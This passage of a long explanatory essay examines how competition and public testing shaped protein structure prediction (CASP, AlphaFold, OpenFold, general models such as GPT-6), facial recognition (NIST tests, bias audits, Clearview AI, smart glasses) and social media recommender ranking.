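The test is CASP, short for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) describes the procedure:

- Laboratories that are about to determine a structure tell the organisers and keep it from the public. They can already send it to the Protein Data Bank, the world's public archive of structures, which currently holds it back for eight weeks, according to CASP's *Call for targets*.
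- The organisers publish only the order of the amino acids.
- Teams submit their predicted structures by a deadline. In 2024, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 predictions for more than 150 targets.
- Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory's structure. An assessor can't compete in the part of the test that he or she judges.
- CASP publishes the predictions and the scores. Teams that don't describe their methods get no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference.

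A developer that tests its own program can mislead other people and itself. The training data may include the answers, since most known structures are in the public archive. The developer may also try several sets of proteins and report the one on which its program did best. In CASP the answers aren't available to train on, and every team in a category gets the same targets.

The 2024 round of the test contradicted some researchers' claims that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, had solved the prediction of RNA and DNA structures. Deep learning methods were usually no better than older ones, and both kinds failed badly when no similar structure was already known.

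Company announcements are harder to judge. In November 2026 Geodesic Intelligence introduced NovaAtom-Lite, which by the company's own figures succeeded on 79% of tests with antibodies and their targets, against 47% for AlphaFold 3 (reported in DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ*). That may be a real advance, but the company ran the comparison itself, so it is weaker evidence than a good result in CASP would be.

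Facial recognition also has public accuracy tests, and antibody design now has a blind competition modelled on CASP. In the antibody competition, 29 organisations took part and a laboratory tested 511 antibodies. But a blind test doesn't stop a team from advertising selectively afterwards. The company Aureka won the first of the competition's three challenges, which was to improve an existing antibody, and calls that challenge the most important of the three (Aureka, 2026).

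### AlphaFold's two jumps

CASP's usual score for a single protein, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom). The score is the average of the four percentages, so 70%, 90%, 98% and 100% would give a score of 89.5.

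Google DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. AlphaFold's median score on the hardest targets was about 59, enough to win clearly. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, had a median of 87 on the hardest targets and 92.4 on all targets. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* gives similar rounded figures, up to 60% for the earlier systems and almost 90% for AlphaFold 2. The targets change each round, so small differences between years mean little, but this difference was very large. CASP describes many of the 2020 predictions as rivalling laboratory structures in accuracy.

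Predictions of complexes, which are several proteins joined together, made a similar leap in 2022. The organisers attribute the progress mainly to deep learning, particularly AlphaFold 2 and methods that other teams built around it. This is good evidence that publishing AlphaFold 2 helped its developer's competitors. Progress levelled off in some key areas in 2024.

The organisers therefore chose harder problems for 2026, including antibodies attached to their targets, which they call a major failure area for current methods. More than 100 research centres took part. A joint team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins and antibody complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a Xinhua news report based on information from the supercomputer centre. The team's system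 runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best candidate. Rankings only compare the entrants, so judging whether anyone has solved the antibody problem requires the scores themselves.

Very little money supports all this. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* records a grant of $638,990 for the 2023 fiscal year, under a project due to end in May 2025. CASP's website still listed the same American institute as its sponsor in 2026, so public support may have continued, though the page may be out of date. The test has the same funding problem as the $3 million medical trial in the earlier example, because all the developers benefit from it whoever pays.

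### Who gets to use the programs

Academics had mixed feelings about DeepMind's 2018 win. Mohammed AlQuraishi, then a research fellow at Harvard, wrote of a "broad sense of existential angst" among people in the field. They worried that the best work would move to industrial laboratories that shared only part of it.

DeepMind at first described AlphaFold 2 only in outline, at the end of 2020. David Baker's group at the University of Washington built its own program, RoseTTAFold, partly from that outline and posted a paper on it in June 2021. The two teams published their full papers and code on the same day a month later.

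DeepMind had sent its paper to *Nature* in May, before the RoseTTAFold paper appeared, so its academic rival did not necessarily force it to publish its code. The competition may have sped up the release or made its terms more generous, but the dates alone don't prove that it did.

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute also opened a free database of predicted structures that summer. It grew to more than 200 million proteins within about a year, and in 2026 the partners, with Nvidia and researchers in Seoul, added almost two million high-confidence predictions of protein complexes. Biologists can look up a protein's predicted structure without running any software. The database greatly benefits people who never paid DeepMind anything, whereas the robotaxi cases involved harm to pedestrians.

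AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, came out in May 2024 without its code. Scientists could use it only through a website, and only for non-commercial work. Roland Dunbrack, a peer reviewer of the *Nature* paper, asked repeatedly for the code and didn't get it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. They objected mainly that nobody could test or reproduce the results.

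DeepMind said openly that the restriction was meant to balance scientists' access against the commercial interests of Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. The restriction protects Isomorphic only if competitors would otherwise use the same tool, so DeepMind's explanation is fairly direct evidence that competition reduced openness.

The protest seems to have partly worked. Within days, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and the timing makes it likely that the letter caused the promise. DeepMind released the model in November 2024. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, anyone can now download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics can get the weights (the trained numbers without which the code is of little use), and only on request. By November, other developers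 had begun to release similar programs, so DeepMind was giving up less than it would have in May.

AlQuraishi, by then a professor at Columbia, co-founded OpenFold in 2021 to reproduce AlphaFold's methods openly. The project needed computing power worth millions of dollars, and drug companies helped pay for it because they didn't want to depend on Google. In return, they get a say in what the project works on and early access to its models. Everyone else gets the models later, along with the code and training data. The link between rivalry and openness is much clearer here than it was in 2021, because Understanding AI reports the funders' motive directly. But the project also meant spending millions of dollars to reproduce something that already existed.

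In late 2026, some of the leading systems are open and others are closed. ESMFold2, released in May, is open source, and its makers used it to build a large new atlas of predicted structures (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). Isomorphic shares its newer system, IsoDDE, only with its partners. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new investment in November and described the system's predictions as moving towards experimental accuracy. CASP was designed to check claims of this kind. The company has raised at least $7.7 billion but has not yet tested a drug in people, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. Patients have therefore not yet benefited from the investment.

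Five drug companies have also jointly trained OpenFold3, the open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 confidential structures of proteins with drug-like molecules attached. Each company kept its structures on its own computers and shared only the resulting changes to the model, so they could cooperate without trusting one another very much. According to Inc. Russia, the new version made highly accurate predictions for more than half of 1,056 test structures, compared with about a third for the original OpenFold3 and about 40% for Boltz-2, another open program. It also beat the versions that each company had trained on its own data alone. But the new version isn't open, so independent researchers can't freely test it.

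### What a race did to the quality of laboratory work

All teams in CASP have the same deadline, so finishing a week early gains them nothing. Biologists who determine structures in the laboratory have no common deadline, and whoever publishes first gets more of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, examined whether competing to publish first makes their work worse. The study covers human scientists, most of them at universities, not AI companies. But it measures how a race affects the quality of work when nobody has an accident, which the robotaxi and medical cases couldn't show.

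Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, which records when each team collected its X-ray data and when it submitted the finished structure. They counted two teams as racing if both worked on the same or nearly the same protein and the second submitted its structure before the first team's became public. This measure misses rivals who gave up early. It also identifies races only afterwards, whereas scientists hurry because they fear one. Promising proteins should attract more rivals, so Hill and Stein also estimated how many citations each structure was likely to attract, using facts known in advance, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it.

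The more promising structures, at the 90th percentile of this scale, had about a 10% chance of being in a race, compared with 6% for those at the 10th. Scientists also finished them about two and a half months sooner, measured from the X-ray session to submission. Hill and Stein combined three standard measures of quality: how detailed the X-ray data were, how well the finished model fitted data that the scientists had set aside, and how many of its angles were physically implausible. The more promising structures were worse by 0.7 standard deviations. On a bell curve, a structure that far below average is worse than about three-quarters of the others.

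Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins are simply harder. Adjusting for the size of each molecule, which is a good predictor of difficulty, shrank the gap by only about a tenth. They also made a comparison with teams that governments fund to determine many different kinds of structure, which care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these teams' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. Quality also fell for the government-funded teams' promising proteins, but less steeply. The remaining difference, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition, is about four months of work and 0.4 standard deviations of quality.

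This estimate assumes that promising proteins are harder by the same amount for both groups. It would be too high if the publicly funded teams were quicker to drop a promising protein that turned out to be difficult, and too low if those teams also cared somewhat about being first.

A survey experiment avoids this problem. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told them, at random, either that another team was almost certainly working on it or that probably nobody was. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, and the others said 17. Those with a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, a drop of 3.4% on Hill and Stein's index. Because of the random assignment, the difference is very likely due to the rival. But the project was imaginary, and only about a tenth of those invited completed the survey. A broader version of the survey,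 with more than 8,000 complete responses from structural biology and other fields, gave mostly similar results.

Other teams later repair most of the damage, but they usually have to repeat the work. Suppose a careful team would need a year to get a good structure, and a hurried team publishes a rough one after six months. A team that wants the good one must usually grow a new crystal and start again, which takes another year. The field then spends 18 months getting a structure that the careful team could have produced in 12. Hill and Stein estimate that such repetition has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. About 35% of the structures from the competitive groups were also too coarse to meet a common standard in drug design. A full account would also have to weigh the benefit of having the first version sooner.

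The difference between winning and losing these races is also smaller than one might expect. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, a companion study of the same field, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, although it received less attention. Scientists evidently hurry even when the stakes are much lower than in the race model's short races, where a losing team gets nothing.

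Public measurement did not prevent the rushing either. Anyone can look up the quality scores of a structure in the Protein Data Bank, but journals and colleagues apparently still value being first more than being a little more precise. In CASP the score decides who wins, so teams are rewarded for care that improves their score. Buyers who want careful work from competing AI companies may therefore need to reward good test results as well as publish them.

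### Misuse of biological design tools

CASP measures accuracy, and a more accurate program is not always safer for everyone. Some AI tools that help scientists design useful molecules could also help design harmful ones. The victims would be outsiders, as in the example of the faulty brakes, and it might be impossible to trace the harm to a particular tool.

Developers have taken some precautions. In March 2024 a group of protein-design scientists published a letter on regulating their own work, and its signatories agreed to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. The check comes at the point where a design on a computer becomes a physical substance. OpenAI uses filters that block potentially hazardous biology questions, and it has let outsiders test its models before release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a 2026 test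 in which OpenAI switched the filters off. On three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, the model scored higher than any SecureBio had tested before, and it could also carry out protein-design work. Because the filters were off, these results don't show how much help an ordinary user could get with them on.

Filters of this kind work only while the developer runs the model, because someone who downloads an open model can remove them. The scientists who protested over AlphaFold 3 had good reasons to want its code, but code that outsiders can inspect and change is also harder to control. And if one developer withholds a risky tool while another publishes an equally good one, the first loses users and credit and at best delays the misuse.

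DeepMind gave a commercial reason for publishing AlphaFold 3 without the code. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest that biosecurity was a reason, but according to ASBMB's opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, DeepMind never explicitly said so. It would therefore be wrong to count AlphaFold 3 as a case of a company choosing safety over openness.

### General models enter the field

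OpenAI once trained a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, for work on proteins. In November 2026 it reported that its general GPT-6 models could design them too. A laboratory made and tested 322 small proteins based on shapes from GPT-6.2, and 35 attached to their targets, the success rate of about 11% mentioned earlier. Each of the five targets had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for a single target, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). In a separate experiment, GPT-6.2 redesigned the parts of existing antibodies that grip their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions still attached. This task was easier because the starting antibodies already worked.

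OpenAI also compared its models with specialised programs on a computer. The table combines figures from Infobae and ITHome's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*.

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised program |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a given feature | 43.7% success (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% success (internal model) | 17.1% (Proteina) |
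| Predicting how a small molecule attaches | about 93% accuracy (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a complete structure (score from 0 to 1) | 0.38 (internal model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The general model does badly on the task in the last row, which is the one CASP began with. A score below 0.5 usually means that the prediction has the wrong overall shape. OpenAI's biggest wins are against two older specialised programs, RFdiffusion from 2023 and DiffDock-L from 2024. Its model lost heavily to ESMFold2, which dates from 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion reported a higher laboratory success rate than OpenAI's own 11%, though the two rates depend on how strictly each team filtered its designs and what it counted as attachment.

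Attaching to a target is also only a first step towards a drug, since a protein can attach without changing what the target does. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI* that Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialised models to remain better at most individual tasks. A general model has the advantage that a scientist can describe a new task to it in words, without retraining it or learning to use another program.

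Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a new competitor. According to UA.News, Xinming Tu, a researcher at the company Phylo, found that Anthropic's latest Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than language models trained specially on proteins. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well general-purpose AI agents that write code can predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of known proteins and much worse without it. They were barely better than chance at picking the best of several attempts at the same protein.

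Some scientists suspect that language models are partly reproducing what they saw in training. OpenAI answers that its model proposed two very different sequences for the same new shape, and that both showed signs of attaching. That is some evidence against simple memorisation, but it covers only one shape. CASP could provide much better evidence on structure prediction, because anyone can enter and its answers aren't yet public. If it keeps to its two-year schedule, the makers of general models can next enter in 2028.

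## Facial recognition and the companies that held back

Facial recognition software does two different jobs. In verification, or one-to-one matching, it compares a face with a single photo, as when an airport gate checks a traveller's face against her passport photo. In identification, or one-to-many matching, it compares a face with every photo in a database to find out whose face it is.

For both jobs, the program first turns each face into a list of numbers, often called a faceprint, and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity is above a threshold, it reports a match. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but makes the program miss more true ones.

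The number of false matches in a search grows with the number of photos searched. Suppose the threshold is set so that two different people match once in a million comparisons. Someone who tries to pass a passport gate with a stranger's passport then has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through, but a search of 12 million photos would return about 12 wrong people on average. Police often use no threshold. The program lists the most similar faces for an officer to look through, so the list will be full of lookalikes if the person they want isn't in the database.

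The harms differ too. A traveller whom the gate rejects has to queue for an officer, while a person whom a search wrongly picks out may not know he was in the database. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours, after a search had matched his driving-licence photo to a poor image of a shoplifter. Better accuracy reduces such mistakes, but it also increases the harm that correct matches can do, because the same search could identify everyone at a protest or help a stalker identify a woman on the train.

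### Twenty times fewer misses

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, runs the main public test of facial recognition programs. Vendors send in their software, and NIST runs it on police, visa and border photos that the vendors have never seen. As in CASP, developers can't choose what their programs are tested on.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) covered 127 programs that searched for faces in databases of up to 12 million people. When the person was in the database, the best program failed to find them in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% for the best program in 2014.

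The whole industry improved, and at least 28 developers beat the best program of 2013. NIST attributed the gains to deep neural networks. Academic and company researchers had openly published much of that technique, so competition among vendors probably explains its fast adoption better than its invention.

Progress has continued, but more slowly. In July 2024 a program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of searches, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Comparing this with the 2018 figure understates the improvement, because NEC's program also had to keep false matches rare. In August 2026 the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its newest program made over 40% fewer errors on visa photos than its 2025 entry. Vendors tend to advertise their best category, but NIST publishes the results, so buyers can look up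 the other categories.

More than 350 programs had entered NIST's one-to-one face matching test by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Iris ID's program ranked 112th on border photos, wrongly rejecting 1.08% of genuine pairs with the threshold set at one false match in a million. The leaders included companies from Kazakhstan, Dubai, China, Slovakia and the United States, so this is not a winner-takes-all race. Competition among many suppliers gave border agencies and travellers better products. The low error rates are for fairly good photos, though, and a frame from a shop's security camera is much harder to match.

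### Naming the companies

A low average error rate can hide a high one for some group of people. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) looked for such gaps in commercial software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. This task differs from recognising a person but relies on similar technology. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard photo collection and 86.2% of another, so a program could do badly on darker skin and still score well overall.

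Their own collection had photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. In 2017 they ran the photos through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three products had error rates below 1% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies about the results and then published them with the companies' names. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same photos in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

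| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error for everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Amazon's software misclassified about 85 of the 271 darker-skinned women as men, while Amazon was selling facial recognition to police. The three named companies all did better than the other two.

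This is an imperfect experiment on public exposure. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of photos to expect the second time, and five companies is a small sample. Still, Microsoft and IBM both released new versions in response to the audit, and a fall from 20.8% to 1.5% in little more than a year is large even for a field that was improving quickly. From the table, I think exposure sped up the repairs, but nobody can estimate well by how much.

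As with the brake part, buyers won't pay for a quality they can't see. Before the audit, a customer couldn't easily find out how well a product worked on darker-skinned women. Afterwards, any journalist could look it up. But the pressure fell mostly on the companies named in the headlines, and mostly to fix the fault the auditors had measured.

Amazon fairly objected that guessing someone's gender is not the same as identifying them, but in December 2019 NIST found related problems in facial recognition itself. Many one-to-one programs gave 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some of the most accurate programs had much smaller gaps, and several from Asian developers had no such gap for Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photos affects these gaps.

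### What Google and Facebook kept back

Years before anyone sold a tool for searching the open web for a stranger's face, Google and Facebook had the photos and engineers to offer one. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a conference that Google had built the technology and withheld it. He worried that people would use it in bad ways as well as good ones, and said that as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop.

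Facebook used facial recognition more narrowly, to suggest which friends to tag in a photo. By 2014 its researchers had a program that could tell whether two photos showed the same person almost as well as people could. Its engineers later built prototypes that named whoever was in front of a camera. In 2023 the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill described one that ran on a phone strapped to a baseball cap. Facebook never released the prototypes, and in 2021 it also shut down tag suggestions and deleted more than a billion faceprints, according to nextpit's *Minority Report in Real Life*.

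These companies probably held back because of legal risk as well as conscience. Since 2008, an Illinois law has let people sue companies that collect their faceprints without consent. KultureGeek's *Meta poursuivi avant même le lancement de la reconnaissance faciale* mentions that Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $650 million to settle such a case. A rich company with hundreds of millions of users has far more to lose under such a law than a start-up does.

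### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a start-up that Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded in New York in 2017, went ahead. Its programs search social networks, news sites and public registers, download every picture with a face in it and store the faceprint with a link to the source, as Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří* explains. A police officer uploads a suspect's photo and gets back matching pictures and links. The database had about 3 billion images when the *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020. It now has more than 70 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*.

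By early 2020 more than 2,200 police forces, companies and individuals had worked with Clearview, according to TRT World's *What do we know about the world's largest 'facial network'?*. Many had only tried it for free. Facing lawsuits, the company cancelled its private customers' accounts, and in 2022 it settled a case in Illinois by agreeing not to sell the database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. In *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, Burt (2026) reports 236 clients, 190 of them police, federal investigators or military bodies. The two counts don't show how much business Clearview lost, because the earlier one included users who never paid.

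Police did benefit from Clearview, which they have used in cases of murder and child abuse, including one in Las Vegas that ended in a 35-year prison sentence. Clearview itself reported that success, and nobody has published a count of how many such cases police would have solved without the software. Clearview first entered NIST's tests in 2021 and did well, so its software turned out much better than Epic's first sepsis model. But police had already used it for at least two years without any independent test, so they were lucky that it worked well.

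The harm falls on the people in Clearview's 70 billion pictures. Almost none of them are customers, and most don't know they are in the database. European regulators have tried to protect them. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines are hard to collect because the company has no office in the European Union and has not appointed the representative there that EU law requires.

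Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A first tribunal sided with Clearview and a higher one mostly with the regulator, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview appealed again. Burt reports that in October 2026 it was arguing that its product does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that the deletion order could end its business. If the second claim is true, the order is a far bigger threat to Clearview than the fine, just as losing its permits was for Cruise.

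Clearview could not afford a large payment in the American class action, so the settlement gave a 23% stake in the company to the people whose faces it had collected. A federal judge approved the settlement in March 2025. At the company's valuation of $225 million, the stake was worth about $52 million. Wainer, in *Take It at Face Value*, points out that Clearview's success depends on the same harms the victims sued over. Liability normally makes a harmful business less profitable, but this settlement would have paid the victims more if the business grew.

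An appeals court threw out the deal in July 2026, though for a different reason. People in Illinois would have received ten shares each, those in New York, California and Virginia five, and everyone else one, according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*. The original representatives of the class had all rejected the settlement, and the lead lawyers had replaced them with four people from one of the favoured groups. The judges saw no inherent problem with paying in shares or letting Clearview keep collecting photos.

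Clearview's product may become more intrusive. In 2022 the company stressed that it supplied only pictures and links, and left the rest to investigators. It has since built a prototype, InquiryIQ, that takes a match and automatically gathers possible addresses, phone numbers, employers, associates and arrest records. Clearview says it has never offered the prototype to customers and has no plans to release it in its present form. In February 2026 the US border agency sought 15 Clearview licences for intelligence staff who map networks of people, the kind of work InquiryIQ would speed up.

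### The limits of 2020

Three large companies restricted their sales of facial recognition in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon stopped police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law governing it.

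Holding back probably cost the companies little. Microsoft said that it had not been selling to American police departments, and IBM's facial recognition business was small. Amazon did give up police customers, but few for a company of its size. The audits had already embarrassed the companies, and after two weeks of protests they could easily drop a small line of business.

The promises also had limits. In 2023 IBM won a contract worth about £55 million for a British government system that matches fingerprints and faces for police and immigration officials. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 pledge, which had ruled out general-purpose products and uses such as mass surveillance. That may be right on a strict reading, but the contract would have surprised many people who applauded the pledge.

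### Faces through glasses

Meta, formerly Facebook, is the largest company to reconsider. It wanted facial recognition in its first camera glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea over technical and ethical problems. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) summarises a February 2026 *New York Times* report that Meta was planning a feature called Name Tag, which would tell wearers who they were looking at. According to people involved, Mark Zuckerberg wanted the feature to set Meta's glasses apart from others. An internal memo recommended launching in a "dynamic political environment", when the groups most likely to attack Meta would be busy with other things.

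This is some of the better evidence that competition weakened a company's restraint. The account of Zuckerberg's motive comes from anonymous people, but they were describing a plan rather than explaining a disaster afterwards. The memo is documentary evidence, but it shows only that Meta expected opposition and hoped to avoid it. In its public reply, Meta mentioned that some products of this kind are already on the market. Two Harvard students had demonstrated this in 2024 by combining Meta's glasses with PimEyes, a face search that anyone can use, to identify strangers on the Boston subway.

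In June 2026, *WIRED* found parts of Name Tag in an app on 50 million phones. Meta removed the code a day later but denied that the two events were connected (Constantin, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, 2026). The code had been in the app since January but was never switched on. It was designed to turn faces into faceprints and compare them with others on the wearer's phone. In September, parents and children in two states sued Meta, alleging that it had used their Facebook and Instagram photos to develop the system. Meta called the suit meritless and said that it had shipped nothing and made no final decision (PYMNTS, *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition*, 2026).

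Even Meta's Name Tag feature would not give everyone the equivalent of Clearview. Meta was considering whether it should recognise only people the wearer already knows on Meta's platforms, or also strangers with public accounts. Including strangers could still cover an enormous number of people, and Meta's partner sold more than seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025.

Google, by contrast, has held back for now. Its new glasses go on sale on 10 December 2026, and its rules forbid apps to identify people by their faces. Google also blurs or masks bystanders' faces on the wearer's phone before its assistant, Gemini, receives the image. Bystanders can't check whether apps follow the rule, and Biometric Update's *Google's AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections* notes that Google's documents don't show anything in the software that would stop another company's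 app from breaking it.

European governments are also getting involved. On 1 December 2026 Henna Virkkunen, a senior EU official, warned that some such features could be illegal, after five countries had asked for a common approach. The same day a Dutch consumer group published tests in which Meta's glasses sent recognisable faces to Meta's servers, although the group says Meta had promised to obscure them first (Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules*). Meta denies processing data unlawfully, and a Dutch court should rule by 24 December.

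### Does holding back just help the least careful company?

People who want to release a risky product often argue that someone worse will do it if they don't. Facial recognition is a good test of this argument because careful companies held back and a less careful one entered the market.

The 2020 limits can't have caused Clearview's rise, since its tool had already spread to those 2,200 users by then. The limits also applied to a different kind of product. Amazon's software searched a police force's own photos, such as mugshots, and a force that lost access to it could turn to NEC, IDEMIA or many other companies with good NIST scores. These companies may have gained some customers, but nobody has shown that they were less careful than Amazon, which had the worst results of the five in the 2018 audit.

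The argument fits the earlier decisions by Google and Facebook better. Clearview, which had little money and no reputation to protect, filled the gap they left, much as a less scrutinised entrant does in the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues. It has continued despite lawsuits and fines that would have deterred Google.

I think Google's restraint still did some good. If Google had added face search to its ordinary search engine, billions of people could have used it on anyone they met. Clearview has a few hundred clients, nearly all of them public bodies. PimEyes is open to everyone, so it is closer to what Google declined to build, but far fewer people know about it. Google might, however, have kept better records of searches than a start-up did, and police might have solved some crimes sooner. I doubt that these benefits would have outweighed the harm from so many more people using face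 search, but I have no measurements to support that judgment.

Restraint also delayed face search of the web, perhaps by two or three of the six years between Schmidt's remark and Clearview's founding. The best program in NIST's test still missed 4% of searches in 2014, even on fairly good photos, so a search of billions of web pictures would have worked badly for much of that period whatever Google did.

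Lawmakers have regulated facial recognition unevenly. Illinois had passed its law before Google said anything about the technology, and San Francisco banned its own police from using it in 2019. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, which is roughly how Clearview built its own. The British government announced plans in November 2026 for a legal framework for police use and a new oversight body, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Congress does not seem to have passed the national law that Microsoft said it was waiting for.

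There is a norm of holding back, but it looks fragile. Google still forbids on its glasses roughly what it withheld in 2011, and Meta has hesitated for five years over a feature that it evidently knows how to build. Both have also paid heavily in lawsuits over biometric data, so it is hard to say how much of the norm would survive without them. The revenue a company gives up by holding back also matters. Clearview's whole business was worth $225 million, an amount Google could ignore. Glasses may become a far larger market, and Meta began to reconsider before any big rival had released the feature. Google similarly found it harder to stay cautious about chatbots once it had a market to lose.

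## Social media feeds and the contest for users' time

Meta could put off adding facial recognition to its glasses for years because they were still a small business. It has much less freedom with its feeds, the streams of posts and videos on Facebook and Instagram, because advertising in them brings in nearly all its money. TikTok and Google's YouTube also sell advertising alongside a feed. The longer people stay on an app, the more advertisements its owner can show them, so these companies compete for people's time.

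### How a recommender ranks posts

The program that chooses the posts is called a recommender. When someone opens an app, it works in four steps:

1. It collects posts that might suit her, some from accounts she follows and some from strangers.
2. For each post, it predicts how likely she is to click, reply or share, and how long she will watch. The predictions rest on what she and similar users did before.
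3. It multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by their scores and puts the highest first.

Suppose a recommender that ranks posts by engagement has to choose between a video on mending a bicycle and a post insulting people who vote for another party. The recommender scores each click as 1 point and each minute of viewing as 1 point, and the company is deciding how many points a reply should earn.

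| | Repair video | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 30% | 20% |
| Expected minutes of viewing | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 8% |
| Score if a reply is worth 5 points | 1.35 | 1.10 |
| Score if a reply is worth 15 points | 1.45 | 1.90 |

The insult ranks first once a reply is worth more than about 8.6 points. The manager who raised the weight on replies may only have wanted livelier conversations.

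Real feeds can weight responses just as unevenly. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. In 2017, Facebook began counting an angry-face reaction five times as much as a like, according to internal documents that a former employee leaked. It cut that weight to zero in 2020, and its data scientists found that users then got less misinformation and violent content but were just as active. The old weight apparently had not increased activity, so competition explains it only if managers wrongly believed they needed it.

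### What TikTok changed

Facebook and Instagram grew by showing people what their friends had posted. TikTok, which launched in the United States in 2018, filled its "For You" feed with short videos from strangers, so new users could enjoy it without knowing anyone on the app. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) credits TikTok with leading the whole industry away from real-world connections. Instagram added its own short-video feature, Reels, in August 2020. YouTube began testing Shorts in India a month later, soon after the Indian government banned TikTok.

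At an antitrust trial in April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg testified that Meta's growth had slowed sharply as TikTok rose and that responding had become urgent. He had a motive to stress the threat, because Meta was trying to prove that it had strong rivals. But the judge largely agreed with him, ruling in November 2025 that the government had not shown that Meta held a monopoly, partly because TikTok and YouTube competed with it for users' time. By then, friends' posts accounted for only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram.

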